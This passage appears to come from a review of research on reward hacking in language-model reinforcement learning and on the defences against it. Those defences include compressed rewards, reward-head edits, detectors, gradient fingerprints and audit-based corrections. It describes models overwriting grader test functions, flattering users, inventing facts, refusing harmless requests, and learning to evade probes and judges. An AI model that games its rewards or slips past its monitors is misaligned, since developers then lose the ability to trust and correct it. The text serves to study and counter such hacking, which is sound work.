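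If the cloud is normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so one can compute how rarely the starting model would produce an answer so far out. The researchers flag an answer when this probability is below 1% and use the share of flagged answers as a warning sign. In runs with an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Tracking it requires no human labels, so it is attractive for deciding when to stop a run. But it measures how unusual the answers are to the reward model, so a policy that learned something new and valuable could also trigger the warning.

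The penalty built on this distance changes the objective to

E[r(x, y) − γ · D(x, y)]

with γ for its strength. It resembles a KL penalty, but a change of wording that leaves S alone costs nothing. Miao and colleagues also show that it amounts to a kind of pessimism. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in S, and that the comparisons determine the weights only up to some uncertainty. Among all the weights compatible with the data, the least favourable ones for a given answer lower its score in proportion to D. The penalty thus takes the worst case over a continuous range of reward models instead of over five. The argument requires that the comparisons come from the starting model and that the numbers in S average zero, and, as with any ensemble, that the true reward lies within the range considered.

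### What the bottleneck and the penalty achieved

The experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the answers of policies trained in different ways. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new methods won and lost against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, leaving out ties.

| Model | InfoRM alone, helpfulness prompts | InfoRM alone, safety prompts | InfoRM with distance penalty, safety prompts |
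|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 39.6 / 24.6 | 47.3 / 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 39.6 / 32.0 | 49.3 / 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 31.5 / 35.5 | 35.5 / 20.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 24.0 / 27.1 | 41.5 / 17.5 |

InfoRM alone did much better than the KL penalty on requests for help. On safety prompts, it lost to the KL penalty slightly more often than it won with two of the four models, and its win rate fell late in training. With the distance penalty added, it won more often than it lost on these prompts with all four models. InfoRM alone also won more often than it lost against ensembles, whichever of the three combination rules they used.

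A fairer test of the penalty uses the same reward model for both policies. With InfoRM, the policy trained with the distance penalty won 51% to 62% of comparisons against the one trained with a KL penalty on helpfulness prompts, and lost 13% to 17%. The gap was smaller on safety prompts, where it won 32% to 37% and lost 22% to 28%. These results are consistent with the claim that a KL penalty holds back useful changes more than the distance penalty does.

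The weakness of this evidence is that it depends on GPT-4, which both judged the comparisons and labelled the hacks. There was no gold score, and none of the tasks had answers that a program could check. The low share of outliers in runs with the penalty is not independent confirmation either, because those runs were trained to keep the distance used to identify outliers small.

A yes/no verifier has no learned score for the bottleneck to improve, but the distance penalty could still help in principle. If a hack is unusual in the compressed space and a correct answer isn't, the penalty would give the hack a lower reward even if the verifier accepts both. This would require training a suitable compressed representation alongside the verifier, and the penalty might also treat long correct solutions as outliers if the starting model rarely writes them.

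### Editing the scoring layer

A developer who already knows some of a reward model's weaknesses can make a narrower repair. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark of flawed answers exposed such weaknesses, propose a method called HARVE for correcting them without retraining. The reward models they studied turn a prompt and answer into a vector h, then compute the score with a linear last step, r = w · h, where w is a fixed vector called the reward head. HARVE edits only w.

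1. For each known weakness, collect the pairs in which the reward model scores the flawed answer above the good one.
2. Average the difference between the two answers' vectors over these pairs. The result is the direction in which that flaw moves h.
3. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the space spanned by all these directions, and replace the head with

w_new = w − α · P · w

Suppose w = (3, 4) and the flaw moves h along the second coordinate. At α = 1, the new head is (3, 0), and the flaw no longer affects the score. At α = 1.25, it is (3, −1), so the flaw lowers the score. The values of α chosen on development data for the eight reward models ranged from 1.10 to 2.50, so every edited model penalises these directions rather than just removing their effect.

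The share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher rose by an average of at least 21 percentage points for the kinds of flaw chosen for repair. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised it by about 7 percentage points. Accuracy on the other kinds of flaw changed little, but the effects on a general benchmark were mixed. One 3-billion-parameter model rose from 32% to 64% on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

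HARVE assumes that a known error corresponds to a few fixed directions in h and that good answers don't depend much on those directions. Liu and colleagues tested reward models on fixed pairs but did not train a policy against the edited ones. Such a policy would probably learn to exploit whatever errors remain. The method can't be used when the verifier is a program such as a test suite, because it has no reward head to edit.

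### Penalties for known shortcuts

For verifiers, the closest equivalent is to add a rule against each known shortcut. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, do this for multiple-choice medical questions. The model must put its reasoning in one marked block and its choice in another, and the verifier checks the choice. Models trained this way tend to state the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, or to write their reasoning outside the block. The reward becomes

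R = w_b · R_binary − w_a · P_answer − w_s · P_structural

R_binary is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one in the required format, and −1 for a wrong choice in the wrong format. P_structural is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the reasoning block. For P_answer, a small language model converts the reasoning into a vector, which is compared with the vectors of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, P_answer equals that similarity.

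With all weights equal to 1, a correct choice after proper reasoning gets a reward of 1, while the same choice after a bare statement with a similarity of 0.8 gets 0.2. The verifier scores both answers alike, so compressing its scores could not separate them. Bin Tarek and Beheshti report less hacking and better-formatted reasoning, with good accuracy compared with their baselines.

The approach assumes that the developer has already seen the shortcut and can describe it in a rule. Each rule is a new proxy with its own gaps. A policy could avoid the similarity threshold by padding the block with medical text irrelevant to its choice, and the formula doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound.

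## What happens when suspected hacks are detected and penalised?

A detector is a classifier that checks every answer during training and flags those that look like hacks. It is more general than a rule against one known shortcut, which affects only the answers that match it. When the detector flags an answer, the developer can subtract a penalty from its reward or exclude the answer from the update.

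### Penalising or dropping an answer

Take the earlier group of eight programs again. The table gives the advantages if the detector flags only the hack.

| Answers | No detector | Hack penalised by 1 | Hack penalised by 2 | Hack dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2) | +0.625 | +0.75 | +0.875 | +0.714 |
| Hack (1) | +0.625 | −0.25 | −1.125 | none |
| Rejected (5) | −0.375 | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.286 |

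A penalty of 1 cancels the hack's reward for passing, so the advantages are the same as under the true reward. Dropping the hack instead leaves seven answers with an average reward of 2/7. Training then neither rewards nor punishes the hack, but the hack's probability can still change because it depends on the same parameters as the other answers.

The two choices also differ when the detector flags one of the correct programs as well as the hack. A penalty of 1 gives that program an advantage of −0.125, so training makes a correct answer less likely, while dropping the program only wastes a correct sample. If the detector misses the hack, neither choice helps, and the hack keeps its advantage of +0.625.

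### The first benchmark

*Steering RL Training* compared penalising suspected hacks with dropping them in its LeetCode environment, where a program can overwrite the grader's test function. The penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer. Each setting had three runs. Without a detector, the hack rate was about 79%. The benchmark measured accuracy on problems without the loophole. The starting model solved about 12% of these.

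An exact detector, based on the real tests, almost eliminated hacking. The hack rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with dropping, and both sets of models solved more problems than those trained without the loophole. The experimenters had not expected this gain and could not explain it. They attribute the remaining hacks under dropping to correct programs that also overwrote the test function. The detector didn't flag these programs, so overwriting became more common, including in some programs that were hacks.

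The other four detectors were imperfect. Two were copies of the exact detector with some verdicts flipped to reduce accuracy to 90% or 70%. The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fourth was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe classified about 80% of answers correctly during training, and the model did not learn to hack in any run with the probe penalty. The 90% accurate detector did worse: the model learned to hack in one run in three, and the average hack rate was 15%. The judge was only about 50% accurate during training, but it flagged 85% to 95% of hacks, and penalising the answers it flagged still gave some protection. When those answers were dropped instead of penalised, the model learned to hack in two of three runs.

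Across all the detectors, the hack rate rose above 20% in four runs that dropped suspected hacks and in one that penalised them. However, dropping preserved more of the learning. At equal detector accuracy, coding accuracy was 2.3 points higher with dropping than with the penalty (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). Inoculation prompting worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the 2026 workshop version, adds the medical environment, which gives partial reward for flattery. Its best interventions gave about the same accuracy as training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. According to the abstract, results varied between runs, so three runs are too few to rank methods that perform similarly.

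### Why a penalty can be too small

The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), found that the model still learned to hack in most coding runs when training penalised answers flagged by a probe or a judge. It used ten runs per setting and trained for up to 400 steps instead of 200. With the probe, final accuracy was slightly below the starting model's. This probe was trained on general examples of deception and flattery, whereas the successful probe in the first benchmark was trained on hacks from the same environment. The earlier probe's success may therefore have depended on examples of hacks that a developer would not have in advance.

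A simple calculation explains much of the failure. In the coding environment, a program earns 3 points for passing and 0.5 for a valid format. Let d be the share of hacks that the detector flags, f the share of other answers that it flags, P the penalty, and s the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem. The average rewards are

hack: 3.5 − dP

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − fP

Hacking pays better whenever

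s < 1 − (d − f) · P/3

With a detector that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues compare this with an honest attempt that has a 35% chance of success, which earns 1.25. But a wrong program that escapes the penalty earns only 0.5, so hacking is still worthwhile on problems that the policy almost never solves. This happened in the run that failed with the 90% accurate detector. Raising the penalty to 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1.

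The next table applies the formula to the follow-up's coding probe at three thresholds, using its error rates on held-out answers. The last two columns give the solving rate below which hacking yields more reward.

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% | never |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 88% | 76% |
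| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 59% | 17% |
| Probe, sensitive threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 52% | 3% |

The policy solved about 35% of problems when hacking rose sharply, so with a penalty of 3, hacking still had a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at every probe threshold. With a penalty of 6, the honest attempt had the higher expected reward at the standard and sensitive thresholds. Consistent with this, light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop hacking in the experiments, while heavier or more frequent ones reduced it.

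Easier problems also reduced hacking. All ten runs without a detector learned to hack on the standard problems, of which the starting model solved 20%. On an easier set, of which it solved 49%, only 60% of runs learned to hack. A hack has a smaller advantage when more of the answers in its group are correct.

### What false positives cost

A sensitive detector flags many good answers. Suppose that a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 200 are correct, 10 are hacks and 790 are wrong, and that the probe flags correct and wrong programs at the same rate. At the standard threshold, the probe catches about 5 hacks and flags 19 correct programs. At the sensitive threshold, it catches about 9 hacks and flags 79 correct programs, which is four more hacks and 60 more correct programs. If hacks had already increased to 300 in 1,000, the sensitive threshold would catch 111 more hacks for the same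 60 correct programs. The number of correct programs flagged per extra hack caught is therefore highest when hacks are rare, which is when the developer is trying to prevent hacking from starting.

If the developer drops flagged answers, the policy at the sensitive threshold learns from only 121 of the 200 correct programs. If the developer instead applies a penalty of 3, the other 79 earn 0.5 points each, the same as an ordinary failure. Wrong programs are falsely penalised at the same rate, so correct programs still lead by 3 points on average, but rewards become much noisier. Ignoring the few hacks, their standard deviation rises from 1.2 to 1.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the normalised lead used in training shrinks by more than a third. A detector that flagged correct programs more often than wrong ones would also reduce the average lead in points.

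### Did models learn to avoid detection?

The main objection to these methods is that training against a detector can teach a model to evade the detector rather than stop hacking. The evidence for this from the first benchmark is only suggestive. In runs where the model learned to hack, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while in the other runs it changed little. Too few runs ended in hacking to establish the cause.

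The follow-up found that in every run with the probe penalty, the policy first exploited errors that the probe had from the beginning. After hacking had become common, the probe also became less sensitive to the model it was monitoring. For the same text, its score was on average 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when applied to the trained model's activations than when applied to the starting model's.

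Judges were also vulnerable. In the first three runs where Qwen3 235B penalised suspected hacks, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A second judge kept in reserve may therefore be a less independent check than it seems.

A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well training with it went. Four judges performed similarly on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained with the most capable one, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of problems, against 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Artificial detectors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Their errors, like random verifier errors, had no pattern for the policy to learn.

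A detector can also lose sensitivity without any visible hacking, so a low hack rate does not show that the detector still works. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the coding environment. When they repeated those runs with a penalty based on the probe, hacking never became common and the probe stayed accurate. The penalty also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems, but the probe's scores fell by 0.32 in these runs.

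Stronger penalties suppress hacking better, but they also make the detector a larger part of what the policy is optimising. In the most extreme setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended in a policy that gave only incorrect answers. Dropping flagged answers kept probes from losing sensitivity, but hacks that the probe had never been able to recognise still spread. Dropping flagged answers brought no benefit when judges were used.

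### Results in three environments

Wong and colleagues then combined the measures that had worked in the coding environment and tested them in two others. They used a more sensitive threshold, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe, dropping the answers that the probe flagged. In the first environment, which is medical, answers get full reward for agreeing with a physician and half for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. In the second, the model writes short biographies and the reward gives double weight to the number of facts, so the model learns to invent them.

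In the medical environment, the improved probe reduced the hack rate by 22.4 points compared with training without a detector, and the improved judge reduced it by 23.2. Both brought the rate down to that of training without the loophole. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The probe had flagged 48% of harmless answers in a test on held-out data, so training can drop many good answers without losing much accuracy.

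Results were less consistent on the biographies. The improved judge lowered the hack rate by 86.2 points, but the probe lowered it by only 9 points because it detected about 30% of the hacks that emerged. Even the judge preserved only part of the useful learning. The share of claims supported by a reference text rose from 23% before training to 32%, compared with 49% in training without the loophole.

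The abstract of the 2026 workshop paper, also called *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, reports that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper reports a return to the starting level for only some interventions and concludes that no method stopped hacking completely without affecting performance.

### A score for taking shortcuts

A detector usually needs examples of hacks, but Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, build their detector from ordinary sentences unrelated to code. Their three-step method is called advantage modification.

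1. Write pairs of similar sentences, one about gaming a measure and one about doing the work properly, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem versus fixing it. The average difference between the model's activations on the two gives a "shortcut direction".
2. Measure how far each answer's activations point in this direction, and convert the result to a score z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average.
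3. If z is positive, multiply the answer's reward by 1 − α · σ(z) before GRPO computes the advantages. Here σ is the sigmoid function and α sets the strength.

The main experiments used α = 2. σ(z) is above 0.5 for any positive z, so the multiplier lies between 0 and −1. A hack with z = 1 that would have earned 3.5 points gets −1.6 instead. A correct program that scores only slightly above average loses nearly all its reward. The method is much harsher than a discount, and by this formula it removes the reward from many correct answers even in a group without hacks.

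The score was higher for a randomly chosen hack than for a randomly chosen other answer about 97% of the time. Wu and Tang trained two small models on LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the test function. The table gives hack rates for tests with the loophole open and accuracies for tests with it closed, both as percentages.

| Training | Phi-4-mini hack rate | Phi-4-mini accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B hack rate | Llama 3.2 3B accuracy |
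|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loophole | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| With loophole, no intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage modification | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

When training had a loophole, advantage modification recovered most of the lost accuracy but left a substantial hack rate. Without a loophole, it reduced Phi-4-mini's accuracy by only 0.2 points, a surprisingly small drop for such a harsh penalty. It also cut Qwen3-4B's hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised its accuracy from 11.5% to 20.1%.

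Whether a policy would learn to lower its shortcut score is an open question. Wu and Tang found that the direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but they checked this in runs that did not penalise the score. The results also have no error bars, and the differences from the judge are modest.

### Gradient fingerprints

Some hacks are hard to recognise from the text. For example, if a prompt leaks the answer to a mathematics problem, a model can copy it and write plausible reasoning around it. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead look at the gradient of each response, which is the change in the model's parameters that would make that response more likely.

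1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and add a small set of trainable parameters to each.
2. Compute the gradient of each answer's probability with respect to these parameters. Compress it with a fixed random matrix and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
3. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

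An answer's distances from the two centres then indicate how likely it is to be a hack. On logic questions, the method had an F1 score of about 80%, a measure that is high only if a detector finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. TRACE, which checks how early in its reasoning a model can give the accepted answer, scored about 60%, and a judge that reads the reasoning scored about 40%. On mathematics, the fingerprints also detected hacking before it became obvious in the text. They became less reliable once hacks exceeded 90% of answers, because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size.

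Wang and colleagues used the detector to filter fine-tuning data rather than to change the reward. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers that the verifier accepted, removed the suspected hacks and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table shows accuracy in percent, with hacks not counted as correct on mathematics and code.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
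|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |
| Full training with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random accepted answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

The fingerprints gave the best filter on all three tasks, but much of the learning was still missing. On mathematics, the filtered model scored 11 points below one trained without the loophole. Much of this gap arose because training stopped early, so a better filter alone might not close it. Filtering only once gives the policy little chance to adapt to the detector. That advantage would disappear if training used the fingerprints at every step.

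### Confining hacks to part of the network

A detector can also be used for gradient routing, which confines selected capabilities to a part of the network chosen in advance, as the talk *Gradient Routing* explains. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) brings the technique to reinforcement learning. For reward hacking, a developer could add a removable set of parameters, let flagged answers update only those parameters, and delete them after training. The hope is that hacks the detector misses will also come to depend on the removable parameters, because those parameters already produce similar behaviour. Training would put less pressure on the policy to avoid detection, since a flagged hack still earns its reward. But if hacking and legitimate problem-solving rely on the same computation, deleting the added parameters could remove some of both.

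### Reconstructing the reward a model has learned

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy already trained with RLHF and infers a reward that would explain its behaviour. If the policy is close to the optimum under a KL penalty, comparing its answers with the starting model's reveals the reward divided by the penalty's weight (r/β), up to a constant for each prompt.

For each prompt, a new reward network receives one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting model, and learns to identify the trained policy's answer. It gives answer i the probability

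exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

With only two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses activations as a combination of a few recognisable features, then splits the reconstructed reward into one contribution per feature. A feature counts as part of hacking if it raises the reward on known hacks and its average contribution on those hacks is more than two standard deviations above normal.

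Suppose answer A has 2 points from legitimate features and 3 from hacking features, while answer B has 3 and 0. Under the reconstructed reward, A wins 5 to 3. Removing the hacking features puts B ahead, 3 to 2, and subtracting them as a penalty widens B's lead, 3 to −1. Beigi and colleagues retrain the policy on either of these corrected rewards. They also try capping the hacking features' total contribution and fine-tuning the policy on its own cleanest answers.

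In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones. The next table compares the repair that subtracts hacking features with other methods. The excess is how far the proxy score exceeds the true reward in a synthetic task. The last column gives refusals of harmless requests in a separate experiment on overcautious models.

| Method | True reward | Excess | Harmless requests refused |
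|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| IR³, hacking features subtracted | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The repaired model also refused slightly more of the harmful requests, 91.2% instead of 89.8%, and the paper reports that general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's. The comparison favours IR³, however, because its diagnosis uses labelled hacks, typically 100 to 500 for each kind of fault, which the other methods don't have. The developer must also complete a full RLHF run before starting the repair. All the tests of the repair used learned reward models, so they don't show whether the method would work on a policy that has learned to exploit a yes/no verifier.

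## Can hacking be reduced without knowing which answers are correct?

The defences described so far succeed in some experiments and fail in others. Moya and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any method that learns about correctness only through the verifier. They compare two situations that look identical during training but require opposite corrections.

### Two accounts of the same training run

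Suppose a verifier accepts two answers to a prompt, A and B, and rejects all others. The policy gives A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time and a rejected answer 20% of the time. A could be correct and B a hack, or the reverse. Both possibilities are consistent with the verifier's decisions, since it accepts both answers.

Suppose two training runs, one under each account, start with the same model and make the same random choices, so they sample the same answer. The verifier's verdict depends only on that answer, so both runs get the same reward and make the same update. The two policies therefore remain identical, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Everything a developer could log, including answers, rewards, gradients and parameters, is the same in both runs however long they last.

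A defence that relies on this record must therefore change the policy in the same way under both accounts. The table shows the effects of three possible changes, in percentage points.

| Change | If A is correct | If B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A rises by 10, B falls by 10 | Hacks −10, correct +10 | Hacks +10, correct −10 |
| A falls by 10, B rises by 10 | Hacks +10, correct −10 | Hacks −10, correct +10 |
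| Both fall by 10 | Hacks −10, correct −10 | Hacks −10, correct −10 |

Every change that reduces hacks also loses correct answers in at least one column. Moya and colleagues call the goal selective control, which means that the probability of hacks must fall while the probability of correct answers does not. They prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee this under every account that fits the verifier. Adding randomness to the method doesn't help, because the random choices carry no information about which account is true.

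The same argument applies to monitoring. A monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm equally often whether some accepted answers are hacks or none are. If it must classify A as correct or incorrect, it gives the same verdict under both accounts, so under one of them it is wrong at least half the time. This error bound holds even if the monitor is given the information that some accepted answers are hacks. The proofs assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but dropping this assumption only adds possible accounts without removing the original two.

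### What follows for regularisation

The KL penalty and gradient regularisation depend only on the policy, the verifier and, for KL, a reference model. They are therefore the same under both accounts, and neither can guarantee selective control.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the hack rate can change by at most

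√((1 − p₀) / 2β)

where p₀ is the share of answers that the verifier accepts at the start. If p₀ is 40%, this formula limits the change to 10 percentage points only when β is at least 30. But at β = 30, the optimal policy would raise acceptance only from 40% to 40.8%, so the policy would learn almost nothing. The limit is also relative to the reference model's own hack rate, which may already be high.

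Moya and colleagues tested gradient regularisation by simulating a regularised policy and scoring it under two accounts with the roles swapped. Without the penalty, training achieved selective control throughout under the first account and never under the second. With the strongest penalty, it never achieved selective control under the first account and achieved it less than a quarter of the time under the second. Tuning the penalty changed which account had the better result, but no setting worked for both.

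Another option is to add a penalty that holds the odds between two accepted answers at the reference model's level. This can undo real progress. If the odds of a correct answer against a hack start at 1:1 and training improves them to 4:1, the penalty pulls them back towards 1:1.

### What the result does not rule out

The theorem covers every account that fits the verifier, including absurd ones. In the train puzzles, one such account is that listing the labels is the correct answer and stating a rule is the hack, which anyone who understands the task can dismiss. Once an assumption excludes one of the two accounts, the proof no longer applies, and a method may succeed. Each main family of methods relies on such an assumption.

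| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Staying close to the starting model | The starting model rarely hacks, and hacking requires a larger change than learning the task |
| Penalties outside the graded answers | Learning to hack disturbs the protected behaviour more than learning the task does |
| Gradient regularisation | Hacks sit on sharp maxima and correct answers on flat ones |
| Trusted update directions | Clean examples reveal the directions that the task needs, and hacks need others |
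| Compressed rewards | The reward model is least reliable where its scores are highest |
| Ensembles | The scorers don't all overrate the same answers |
| Detectors | Hacks look different from correct answers in their text, activations or gradients |

The theorem doesn't strictly cover methods that bring in outside information, such as clean examples, a second reward model or labelled hacks. Even a little of this information can help a lot if the method's assumption is right. Wang and colleagues use gradient fingerprints to label two clusters of answers, with a language model's verdicts on only 32 of them. If hacks and correct answers don't form separate clusters, this method will mislabel many of the other answers.

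Developers can rarely confirm these assumptions from the training record. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models appeared to satisfy the first assumption until reinforcement learning began.

### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues propose to supply the missing information with audits, which are trustworthy checks of whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method, projected audit correction, adds the following steps to training.

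1. Compute g, the gradient of the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. Ordinary training follows this direction.
2. Audit some of the accepted answers and use the hacks among them to estimate h, the gradient of the probability of hacks. If each accepted answer has a 25% chance of an audit, each audited hack counts four times, which makes the estimate correct on average.
3. Remove the part of h that points along g:

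h⊥ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) g

4. Update the policy with g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

A simpler method, the raw audit correction, subtracts λh without step 3. This can suppress correct answers along with hacks, because both depend on the same parameters. The projection in step 3 makes the correction perpendicular to g, so the correction doesn't change the instantaneous rate at which acceptance grows. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the probability of acceptance is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a hack. Any probability the correction takes from hacks therefore goes to correct answers.

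Suppose a policy has two parameters, with g = (4, 0) and h = (2, 1). The gradient for correct answers is then g − h = (2, −1), and h⊥ is (0, 1). The table shows how fast each probability changes, in arbitrary units.

| Update | Acceptance | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +16 | +8 | +8 |
| Raw correction, λ = 3 | −8 | −7 | −1 |
| Projected correction, λ = 10 | +16 | −2 | +18 |

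The projected correction must be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards hacks. Hacks become less likely when

λ‖h⊥‖² > h · g

which in this example means a λ above 8. If h pointed exactly along g, h⊥ would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

The theorem guarantees selective control when this inequality holds, the gradients are exact, and the audits cover every hack the policy could produce during the period in question. A further condition limits the hacked share q over the whole period. With p for the acceptance probability, ‖h⊥‖²/p must always be at least κq for some positive constant κ. Then

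q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

where D is an upper limit on how fast the verifier's reward alone would raise the log-odds of hacks against correct answers. The influence of the initial hacked share fades, leaving a limit of D/4λκ. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, this is 5%.

The correction works with full audit coverage, but it can also work with fewer audits if the audited hacks have a gradient similar to that of hacks in general. It is not guaranteed to work against a type of hack that the audits never cover.

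### Tests of the correction

The first tests used contextual bandits, simulations in which a small neural network chose one answer to each prompt from a fixed list of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Ordinary training and gradient regularisation both made hacks more common. The raw correction initially reduced both hacks and correct answers, while the projected correction reduced hacks and increased correct answers throughout. But when audits covered only a small part of the hacks, many remained. These simulations favour the projected correction, because the researchers chose features that made the raw correction work against correct answers at first.

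The method was then tested on the digit-replacement task, in which Qwen2-0.5B can pass the verifier by copying a flawed hint. All runs started from the same fine-tuned model. The table shows percentages on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | None | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| Raw correction | All | 98.4 | 1.2 |
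| Projected correction | All | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| Raw correction | One quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| Projected correction | One quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 |

With audits, both corrections led to mostly correct answers, whereas GRPO alone led to almost none. Full auditing was expected to work, because auditing every accepted answer amounts to having a perfect verifier. More usefully, the projected correction kept most of the benefit with about 72 audits per run instead of 293.

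The projection mattered less than the audits. Progress was faster with it, with 85.0% of answers correct after five rounds against 65.6% for the raw correction, but the raw correction did at least as well by the end. The paper doesn't test the simplest use of the same labels, which is to give no reward to hacks found by the audits.

The task is also much easier to audit than most real ones. The same hack worked on every prompt, so auditing a few examples gave information about all the others. A coding model might instead find dozens of unrelated exploits, each too rare to appear in a small audit.

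The audits in these experiments also made no errors. If audits miss a random fraction a of hacks and wrongly flag a random fraction b of correct answers, the formula implies that the projected correction keeps 1 − a − b of its strength on average. Random verifier errors similarly shrink the advantage of a correct answer without reversing it.

Systematic errors are more dangerous, because training keeps rewarding any kind of hack that the audits consistently approve. Even an exact checker can make errors if its rules are out of date. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a version of their access rules with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of all possible situations. Stronger models can also make mistakes as auditors. In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts on the starting model's answers, compared with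 76% to 82% for the weak grader.

### Held-out tests

For code, a developer can check a model's programs with tests that are not used to compute the reward. In seven of the ten baseline runs in *hacktrace* (2026), the trained model passed the visible tests 90% to 100% of the time but the full set only 1.7% of the time, so these runs would have looked successful from the visible results alone.

Khalifa and colleagues warn that a failed hidden test doesn't establish that the model cheated, because an honest attempt may contain a bug. This doesn't matter for an audit, since the correction depends only on whether the program is right. A wrong program that passes the hidden tests is a more serious problem. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, describes three cases in which a coding agent passed both the visible and the held-out tests with a heuristic that did not solve the problem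 in general. Once a developer uses hidden tests in the reward, they become part of the verifier, and the impossibility result applies to whatever errors the combined tests still accept.

Developers can also use a stronger model to audit a run periodically. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to check answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint of a mathematics run. After about 450 training steps, the reward from a fine-tuned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters diverged sharply from GPT-4o's judgments. Developers can use such checks to decide when to stop, but the checks don't correct the policy unless their results are used in training.

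### Fresh labels for the current policy

In RLHF, the comparisons used to train the reward model go out of date as the policy changes. The usual remedy is online RLHF, which repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, collects new preferences about them, and updates the reward model and the policy (*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, 2025).

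New labels are valuable because they cover the answers the policy now gives. If 0.1% of the starting model's answers are hacks, a sample of 100 has a less than 10% chance of containing any. Once hacks make up 10% of answers, a sample of the same size will contain about ten. But people must still recognise the hacks, and new labels don't remove a bias the labellers share.

Collecting new labels during training doesn't guarantee stability. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which used simulated raters, reports that earlier online methods deteriorated after some number of batches. The paper's method alternates updates to the reward model and the policy, but it also needed a modification called an "affirmative nudge" to perform well.

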